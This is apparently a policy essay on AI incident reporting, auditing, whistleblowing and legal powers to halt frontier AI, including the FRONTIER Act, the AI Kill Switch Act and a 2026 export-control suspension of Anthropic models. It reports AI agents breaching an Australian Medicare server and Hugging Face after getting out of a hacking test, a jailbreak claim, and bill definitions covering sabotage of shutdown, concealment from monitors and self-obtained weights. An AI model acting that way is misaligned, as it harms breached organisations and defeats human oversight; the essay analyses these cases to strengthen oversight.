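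These deadlines may discourage a company from looking for incidents, because a developer that seldom reviews its agents' activity discovers fewer of them and has less to report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline starts to run when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which doesn't cover facts that the developer could easily have learned. Export law treats chip sellers who avoid finding out where their goods go as if they knew. Congress could similarly start the deadline when a competent review of the logs would have revealed the incident. It could also require developers to keep records of their agents' internet activity and check them within a few days.

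Such a duty would take more work than writing a report, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. But automated monitoring could do most of the reviewing, and a company that trains agents on the open internet has its own reasons to want such monitoring.

### Would the breach have counted?

The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the incident only if the agent deceived the company or if the incident counted as a loss of control, which the bill does not define. The bill's other categories would not have applied, because the agent did not steal model weights or cause damage on a catastrophic scale.

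A regulator could argue that OpenAI had lost control of an agent that was running commands on a foreign government's server without the company's knowledge. OpenAI could answer that it could have stopped the run at any time, and that the agent was still working on the question it had been given. Both readings seem reasonable, and a company's lawyers would probably choose the second. The bill gives the under secretary several rules to write, but not a definition of loss of control.

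Defining which incidents companies must report can take years. Congress passed a law on cyber incident reporting for critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the definition was still not settled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators could avoid some of this delay by listing concrete events. An obvious one to include would be an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a computer system outside the company. Such an event is easy to recognise without estimating catastrophic risk, and the category covers both the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches.

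SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the Medicare breach. It requires developers to report loss of control, or unauthorised access to weights, only when someone dies or is physically injured. They must report a deceptive model even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A government that received only these reports would hear about a disaster, or about a model that had clearly acted against its developer, but would learn little about the smaller failures that might come first.

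There is little evidence yet on whether developers obey SB 53. Anyone can check whether a company has published the safety framework the law requires, but incident reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first summary of these reports in 2027, without identifying companies. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that companies had failed to notice incidents, or that their lawyers had read the definitions narrowly.

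The penalties are also modest. The FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of up to $1 million for each day a report was late, or about $26 million for a report due on 15 August and delivered on 10 September. The bill calls a developer "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, among other tests, so that fine would be at most about half a percent of the developer's revenue over that period. A company that feared a halt might think a month's delay was worth the fine.

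### Models that never leave the company

The Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and developers publish much of their information about a model only when they release it. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report on a new model, including its risk assessments, before or when it deploys the model. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. The government's early look under Executive Order 14409 also begins only when a developer plans to share the model with others.

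This is a serious gap for a halt because the most dangerous model may be one that a company uses only for its own research. An internal model can help design its successor and may run with fewer safeguards than a public one. A developer that expected a halt could also delay a release to avoid attention while still using the model internally.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both address the gap by requiring large developers to send the government quarterly summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. That at least obliges someone at the company to make an assessment, and officials would learn which risks the developer takes seriously. But the developer decides what the evidence shows, and a summary might omit a breach like the one in June because the damage was so far below the catastrophic level. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can also change the schedule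 if the under secretary agrees.

Three months may also be too long to wait between summaries. A summary sent at the end of June would have left out the Medicare breach because OpenAI had not yet found it. If AI systems start to do much of a company's research, its internal models could improve a good deal between summaries. Moran's bill would require a developer to report within seven days of finding evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful AI. Commerce would then have to notify congressional leaders and relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. This trigger is probably the most relevant of those proposed to people who want a halt, because a model that improves other models could take development past the point where a halt would help.

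To count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company must meet both the spending test and the revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would not qualify, however capable its models were. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but not register, send quarterly summaries or hire an auditor. A company working only on superintelligence, with no product to sell in the meantime, fits this description closely.

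The bill allows the under secretary to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. As algorithms improve, Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. The restriction protects small companies from an official who wants to extend the rules, but letting the under secretary lower that threshold with notice to Congress would offer much of the same protection.

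Officials could use the registry to contact large developers on the first day of a halt. Those developers would have to give the under secretary three points of contact and the names of their main owners, and renew the information every year. But officials would not know how many chips each company controlled, which cloud providers it used, or what share of its computing power went to training. They would need that last figure as a starting point for an order that required companies to move all their compute to outside customers, and none of the reporting laws and bills in the table requires developers to report it.

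### What auditors could add

An auditor can check whether a company's reports are true and look for things it has left out. The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of audit. In one, large developers would hire an outside firm each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. This would catch a company that had promised to monitor its agents and failed to, but not one that had promised too little in its framework.

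For very large developers, the bill adds assessments by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. Its staff could demand unredacted records and access to systems and employees, and they would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, including for internal models. They would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If new information overturned an earlier finding, they would have to report it within seven days. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

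These organisations could supply a much better trigger for a halt than the companies' own reports because, unlike the companies, they would not lose revenue if the government intervened. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competing organisations can improve their methods faster than legislators can revise a law. It wants the government to be able to act on weaknesses the organisations find, without waiting until a catastrophe is imminent.

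Competition could also lower standards. Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so a strict one might lose customers to a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest, the power to revoke licences and a yearly review of the market by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. But it shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone can prove wilful misconduct. Enforcement would therefore depend on the under secretary noticing poor work, possibly after the harm had occurred.

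The verifiers also apply a looser standard than the term "acceptable mitigation" suggests. The bill counts mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who expected a model to cure many diseases could accept a substantial chance of disaster that a verifier who doubted the cures would reject. Barnett and Scher would probably reject a test that lets a company weigh ordinary benefits against the risk of extinction. Supporters of faster development might think the test is right, because delaying real cures would also lead to deaths.

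Government testing has a different weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology considers a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. CAISI's staff and tools would limit how effective the requirement could be.

Assessments would start slowly, whoever carried them out. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in December 2026, the rules for verifiers would be due in June 2027, and very large developers could wait until a year after the first licence to hire a verifier. The earliest compulsory assessments might therefore begin in mid-2028. The incident reporting system would be due within 180 days, which is another reason to improve the definitions first.

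Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems, could see problems sooner than an auditor who visits twice a year. In the Medicare case, they could have learned of the breach on 12 August with everyone else and told the government if their contract allowed it. To find it in June, they would have needed access to the right logs and time to search them. The FRONTIER Act requires ongoing assessment but leaves its form open, so a verifier could place staff inside a company. Under the Act, a very large developer could not end its assessments when it disliked the findings, a protection that METR's voluntary access at Anthropic lacks, but it could still replace the organisation doing them.

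### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees may know about a problem before any auditor does, and they may also know that their managers have decided not to report it. For 29 days, some people at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and Services Australia did not. A protected channel for employees' reports could have been useful in that period, but not in the first 54 days, when apparently nobody knew.

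SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a breach while working on something else might not be protected. CSIS finds whistleblower protection in most of the frameworks it compares, but not in the RAISE Act.

Congress has not yet passed a bill to protect AI company employees who report incidents. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act included such protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the sponsors' summary of the July version lists no such section. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a vote. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident in confidence. But the under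 secretary would have to review only developers' reports and could ignore an employee's. Confidentiality also gives limited protection when only a few people at a company knew about the incident, because the company could guess who reported it.

Whistleblower protection is probably the least burdensome measure here for what it could add. It requires nothing of a company that behaves well, needs no compute threshold, and covers internal models as well as public ones. It also makes every other report more reliable, because a manager tempted to hide an incident must consider that someone else who knows might report it. It cannot replace monitoring, and a mistaken employee could raise a false alarm, so the government must be able to check claims quickly.

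### Who receives the warning?

A report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Nobody in Services Australia read OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. If the company had faced a 72-hour deadline and the delays in government had been the same, the prime minister's office would have heard on 24 August, 66 days after the breach. In a real emergency, the nine-day delay would matter far more than the difference between a 72-hour and a five-day deadline.

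OpenAI's first account was also wrong on one point. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company later said that the model had retrieved material that included credentials. Early reports often contain such mistakes, so short deadlines work best when developers can correct their reports. The FRONTIER Act allows developers to amend a report, and Moran's bill provides for a first notice followed by further details.

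In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review each developer's report and limit access to officials who need to know. It would not set a deadline for telling the president about an incident. The president and Congress would receive a regular report each year, starting in 2028, containing anonymous totals. Moran's 48-hour notice to congressional leaders is better suited to an emergency, and Congress could add the president to it at no cost.

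Neither bill would have guaranteed that Australia heard any sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports go to the Commerce Department and, when lives are in immediate danger, to the police, but no one is required to notify the victim. The Commerce Department might have told the Australian government, or it might have kept the report confidential to protect an American company.

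## Does the legal power to stop an AI system already exist?

Officials who receive a timely warning also need the legal authority to act on it. The United States has no law written for stopping an AI system. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic take its two most powerful models offline worldwide, and the company complied within hours.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

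Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Both use the same underlying model. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a smaller group of customers.

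On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic did not collect its users' nationalities, as the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

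Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. The administration's account came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

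Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The technique, as Anthropic understood it, was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. According to HEAL Security, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

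On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In exchange, Anthropic promised to watch for and address security problems, report malicious use to the government, and contribute to standards for later models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

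### How export law reached a model on American servers

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

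Part of the order relied on the deemed export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving controlled technology to an Indian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa therefore counts as an export to India, even though nothing has left California. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule.

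It is doubtful that the law allows everything Commerce did. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it restricted foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received a "release" of the model. BIS has traditionally used that word for handing over something like source code, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights. BIS has also classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules and advised that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

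Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away more than it seems to, because a rival developer can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this, which is called distillation. But the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat with a model a deemed export if the possibility of recovering source code does not make object code one.

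Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and thinks the legal framework is at least plausible. The model's weights are clearly technology, and some of its answers might be too, such as information needed to develop cyberattack tools. But a control on weights would apply only to the foreign staff who handle them, possibly including researchers needed to repair the model. A control on dangerous answers would justify a total ban on foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

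The one lawsuit that raised these questions ended before a judge decided them. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted. The company dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

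In an emergency, a legally doubtful power may be enough to stop an AI system for a few weeks. Anthropic obeyed the order before disputing it, and Legion did not sue until eleven days after the order. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to settle quickly, because it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier. A halt of several months would give a company far more reason to sue and would give a court enough time to suspend the order.

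### What the order left running

Lutnick's letter covered access to and transfers of the models but did not mention training. Anthropic's American staff could keep using Mythos 5 for research and could train its successor, although losing their foreign colleagues would probably have slowed them down.

An export order cuts off customers but lets companies keep improving their models, which is almost the reverse of the short halt that the AI Futures Project proposes. It could even speed up research, since chips no longer used to serve customers are free for other work. Commerce could have sent the same letter to every American developer on the same evening, but that would have paused sales rather than development.

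The order's global reach was also partly an accident. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans. Companies now have a reason to find out, and Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and how those users access frontier models. As the industry gets better at this, a similar order will cut off fewer users.

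### Emergency powers and the European alternative

The president has broader powers than BIS, but they are no better suited to a halt. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency and block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, provided the threat comes at least in substantial part from abroad. A foreign intelligence service using an American model would meet that condition, but an American model that escapes from its American developer hardly would.

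The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so the act may cover remote access more easily than export law does. But it forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it a shakier legal basis than the one Commerce chose. The Supreme Court was interpreting the same act when it ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs.

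The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to controlling what happens inside a company. It allows the president to make firms put defence orders ahead of other orders and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. President Biden relied on it for the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. A president who wanted to stop a training run might claim to be allocating the company's computing power to other uses.

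Using the Defense Production Act to stop an AI system would stretch a law meant to get factories to produce more. The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. The courts have also stopped a president who went beyond what Congress had authorised in an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike.

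The European Union has a power written specifically for AI models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. European officials therefore have much clearer authority over a released model than American officials have. But they can only keep a model off the EU market, and a company shut out of Europe could continue training in Texas.

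### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July 2026 to replace this improvised use of existing law with a dedicated statute. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. A month earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*.

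The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would require each such company to be able to do four things:

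- stop the system from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down altogether

DHS would also have to consider requiring gentler controls, such as the ability to slow a system down, give it less computing power, disable one dangerous capability, or move a hospital or power company that depends on it to an earlier version. The department would have 90 days to write these rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

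The duty to keep a working switch is a light-touch measure, since it leaves a company in charge of its models and probably costs little beside the price of training one. The bill's emergency power is not. DHS could use it after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
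- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from whatever monitors it or shuts it down
- loss of control, defined as the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended

The FRONTIER Act lacks that kind of definition of loss of control. The definition's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission.

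The department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but it would not need their agreement. Its order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the system's weights and operating records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check by auditing the company or inspecting its premises. Anadolu Agency points out that they would not get their own shutdown button or direct access to the company's servers.

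A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary of homeland security to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This process is quick enough for an emergency and, unlike the June letter, gives the company a clear way to go to court.

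The penalties could be too small to deter the largest companies. DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, though either fine would require a hearing first. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a system would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and still be better off leaving the system on. But the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, and executives would find it much riskier to defy a judge.

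### Would it cover the cases its sponsors cite?

The Hugging Face attack can't have prompted the draft of Lieu and Moran's bill, although they presented the bill as a response to the attack and the Fable 5 affair when they introduced it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the source.

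It is also doubtful that DHS could have used the act against OpenAI. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during a test of the models' hacking skills. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, and Broadband Breakfast notes that at least one of the models involved was unreleased.

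The breach of the Australian Medicare site raises the same problem, because OpenAI never meant to release that model either. DHS could probably add internal models without going back to Congress, because the bill directs it to update by rule which companies and systems the act covers, first within 90 days and then every year. The bill does not let DHS change the definition of an incident, which contains the exemption for testing. Congress could narrow that exemption so that it ends as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test.

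The bill covers the Fable 5 case even less well. Someone who tricks a model into helping with an attack has misused it, but the model has not pursued a goal of its own. DHS also could not have acted on what a hacker might do later, because an order requires an incident that "has occurred". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in a passage about the controls that companies should be able to apply, although Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act on such a risk.

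Many people who want the option of a halt fear a system whose first serious failure could not be undone. A power triggered by ten deaths could come too late to stop such a system. The bill's other triggers require no deaths, but officials would still have to wait for a system to misbehave after its release, and then notice that it had.

Another House bill would let officials intervene earlier. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to test a model for dangerous abilities, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline,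 the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from agency delays, but a shortage of testers could let a dangerous model through.

| Power | Model on sale | Model used only inside the company | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence letter | Stops foreign users, and everyone else if the company cannot tell them apart | Stops foreign staff | Stops foreign staff from handling the model |
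| EU AI Act | Stops sales in the EU | Mostly out of reach | Out of reach |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Slows or stops the system after an incident | Out of reach unless DHS widens the coverage | Not mentioned |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Delays release | Probably out of reach | Out of reach |

The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a company's AI development is the only one before Congress that clearly covers the activity most halt proposals would stop. Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS could perhaps argue that "action proportionate" to an incident includes stopping work on the next version of a system, but a company would have a good chance of defeating that argument in court.

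Neither the American AI Security Act nor the Kill Switch Act had left committee by late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends, and he will have more influence from January, when he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

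### Could a government abuse the power to stop AI?

The June order alarmed people partly because the government had already tried to blacklist Anthropic as a risk to military supply chains. The government did this because the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. When the export order came, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

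None of this proves that Lutnick acted out of spite. Officials may have sincerely believed that the jailbreak was dangerous. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the lawyer Loveless sets out the case that the cautious course was to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. An emergency power that required proof in advance would be little use. But because Lutnick gave no reasons, nobody outside the government could tell whether officials sincerely believed there was an emergency or were acting out of spite.

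The way the order ended is also open to criticism. Commerce decided which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5 early, and it dropped the controls once Anthropic made promises that no statute required. The promises were sensible, but a less scrupulous official could use the same method to reward friendly firms, or to make a company change what its model tells voters about the president.

The government switched off two models with its June order without any new statute, so Congress probably wouldn't prevent such abuse by leaving the power out of the law. A law with clear limits could make abuse harder, but only if it replaced the improvised powers. The Kill Switch Act would not replace them, because it would leave Commerce free to send another letter.

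Anthropic did not object to a power to block unsafe models, but wanted it to rest on a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had written a few days before the order that such a power should depend on an outside assessment of the model and be protected against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Developers have an obvious interest in limiting officials' discretion, but these safeguards would also help people who want a halt, because a court is less likely to strike down an order backed by evidence.

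The Kill Switch Act meets some of these demands. It defines the incidents that justify an order, requires a proportionate response and makes the secretary explain the order to Congress. But the secretary is a political appointee who would judge the incident, choose the response and hear the first appeal. The bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress and no expiry date for orders. If orders lapsed after 30 days unless an independent technical body confirmed the danger, the secretary could still act fast enough in an emergency, but it would be much harder to use an order as a punishment.

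Critics also worry that such a law would reassure people more than protect them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of a "false baseline of safety". A company could meet every legal requirement while its model remained dangerous, and officials might relax because they knew a switch existed.

The Kill Switch Act is open to this criticism because it does not expressly require anyone to test the switch. A company that discovered a technical defect would not break the law if it fixed the defect within 30 days. DHS could address much of the problem by requiring a yearly drill in which a company shuts down a copy of its system while inspectors watch and time it. The inspectors would also learn, before a real order cut off service, which hospitals and power companies had no backup.

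## Would national preparations carry over to an international halt?

Even a well-drafted American law could stop only the companies that American officials can reach. Barnett and Scher want a global halt because they think an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger everyone, whichever country built it. That halt might have to last for decades, but if the United States stopped alone, published estimates suggest its rivals would catch up in about four months to a year.

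The AI Futures Project also prefers an international agreement, which it thinks could provide years and perhaps decades of extra time, but it sees value in slowing American companies first. Chinese developers copy American models and algorithms, so they would slow down too. The group also believes that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign state. If a company races ahead, China may therefore end up with the same model, so slowing down to improve security could give the company a larger lead.

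The argument about theft should appeal even to people who only want to win the race, but it works only if companies spend the time on security. The argument about copying is less certain, because Chinese developers may depend less on American work than the group thinks, in which case they could catch up in as little as four months.

The AI Futures Project adds that China might also choose to slow down, and that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. But by then the two countries would be level, and each would have more reason to cut corners than a country with a comfortable lead. The group acknowledges that an early slowdown could leave less room for a later one, when the models are more dangerous.

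Short delays use up less of the American lead. The Business Times reports that Amodei wants Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. One such delay is shorter than even the lowest estimate of the lead, but a delay for every new model could add up to much more.

### What could another government check for itself?

National measures inform a country's own officials, but a Chinese official has little reason to believe an American register of chips. The table separates what a foreign government could check without the other country's permission from what it would have to take on trust.

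| National measure | What a foreign government could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Register of data centres | Large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, from satellite images | The number of chips inside, and small sites |
| Chip sales records | Chips that its own companies sold | Chips made and sold within the other country |
| Location checks | Replies to its own servers, if the other country allows them | That nobody has copied a chip's key or left chips out of the system |
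| Incident reports | Incidents that affect its own computers | Everything else |
| Auditors inside companies | Nothing, unless it can send its own | The auditors' findings |
| Legal power to order a halt | The text of the law and any public use of it | Whether officials would use it against a favoured company |

China could watch American data centres by satellite, but it would need people or devices inside them to learn whether a company was training a model. The AI Futures Project expects China and the United States to demand more access under an international agreement than a domestic rule would require, and to find it harder to agree on auditors.

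An international agreement can also change whether a measure is worth taking. The group favors publishing all AI research under such an agreement, partly because this would make cheating easier to notice. It is less keen on the United States doing this alone, since American companies would give away their methods and get nothing in return.

### From declarations to inspections

Rival governments have dealt with similar problems before, and they usually began with definitions and declarations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires monitoring of the civilian chemical industry, which uses some of the same ingredients. It lists the chemicals it covers and sets quantities above which a government must declare a factory. A government then has 30 days after joining to declare its weapons, storage sites and relevant civilian plants.

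Inspectors visit the weapons sites and compare them with the declaration. Governments update their industrial declarations every year, and inspectors check a selection of the plants. A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, though no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

The United States missed the deadline for its industrial declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention because it had no law requiring companies to report. Congress passed one in October 1998, and the Commerce Department bureau now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collected the declarations, which were submitted in 2000, nearly three years late. This delay is probably the best evidence that light national measures would carry over to an international halt. A government that already requires companies to report chips and training runs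 could complete an AI declaration within weeks, while a government without such a law might still be drafting one when the halt was due to begin.

Declarations can be false. After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, inspectors spent years finding gaps in its account. But the declaration gave them specific claims to test.

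New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how two rivals can keep checking each other. It took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged databases of their forces within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, updated them every six months, and notified each other of changes between updates. They also gave every missile and bomber its own identification number.

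Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. An official who lied about even a few missiles risked exposure on every visit. The system still depended on both governments wanting to continue it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

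### How chips differ from warheads and chemicals

An AI agreement could borrow most of these steps. It could count computing power in H100 equivalents and give each chip an identification number. Whether inspectors could handle the number of clusters depends on the agreement's size limit. The world had around 22 million H100 equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, which would fill at most 220 clusters of 100,000 chips. Under the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty, it could fill more than a million.

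The stock also changes much faster than a missile force. If computing power grows tenfold in two years, it grows by almost 80% between half-yearly declarations.

The bigger difficulty is that operators can switch chips from one use to another within hours. A missile is still a missile months after inspectors count it, but a cluster used to answer customers' questions one day can be used to train a model the next, with no visible change to the building. Inspectors would therefore have to watch continuously. There is some precedent for this, since American inspectors were stationed at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, from 1988 to 2009 to check what came out. Another possibility is to refit data centres so that they can run models but not train them, which is part of the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement.

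Model weights have no good equivalent in either treaty. Inspectors can watch workers destroy a warhead or a tonne of nerve agent, but nobody can prove that they have deleted the last copy of a file.

Inspectors must also catch a violation early enough for other governments to respond. American officials said that the 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Chips could allow a much faster breakout. If a government diverted 200,000 H100 equivalents, about a tenth of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025, and ran them at 40% of full speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks.

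A government that started with an existing model's weights could need even less time. If the agreement had required it to remove the chips and store them under seal, it would first have to reinstall them, which could take weeks or months. A mild halt that leaves chips running for customers is easier for companies to accept, but it therefore needs much faster inspection.

A long agreement may also make breakout more dangerous over time. The AI Futures Project warns that countries could build up a great deal of computing power that they weren't using to improve AI, then switch all of it to improving AI if the agreement collapsed. It therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that no country could count on keeping its chips after a collapse.

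### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The US and Chinese governments are still a long way from exchanging declarations. In 2023 they held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. At follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally sees an American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

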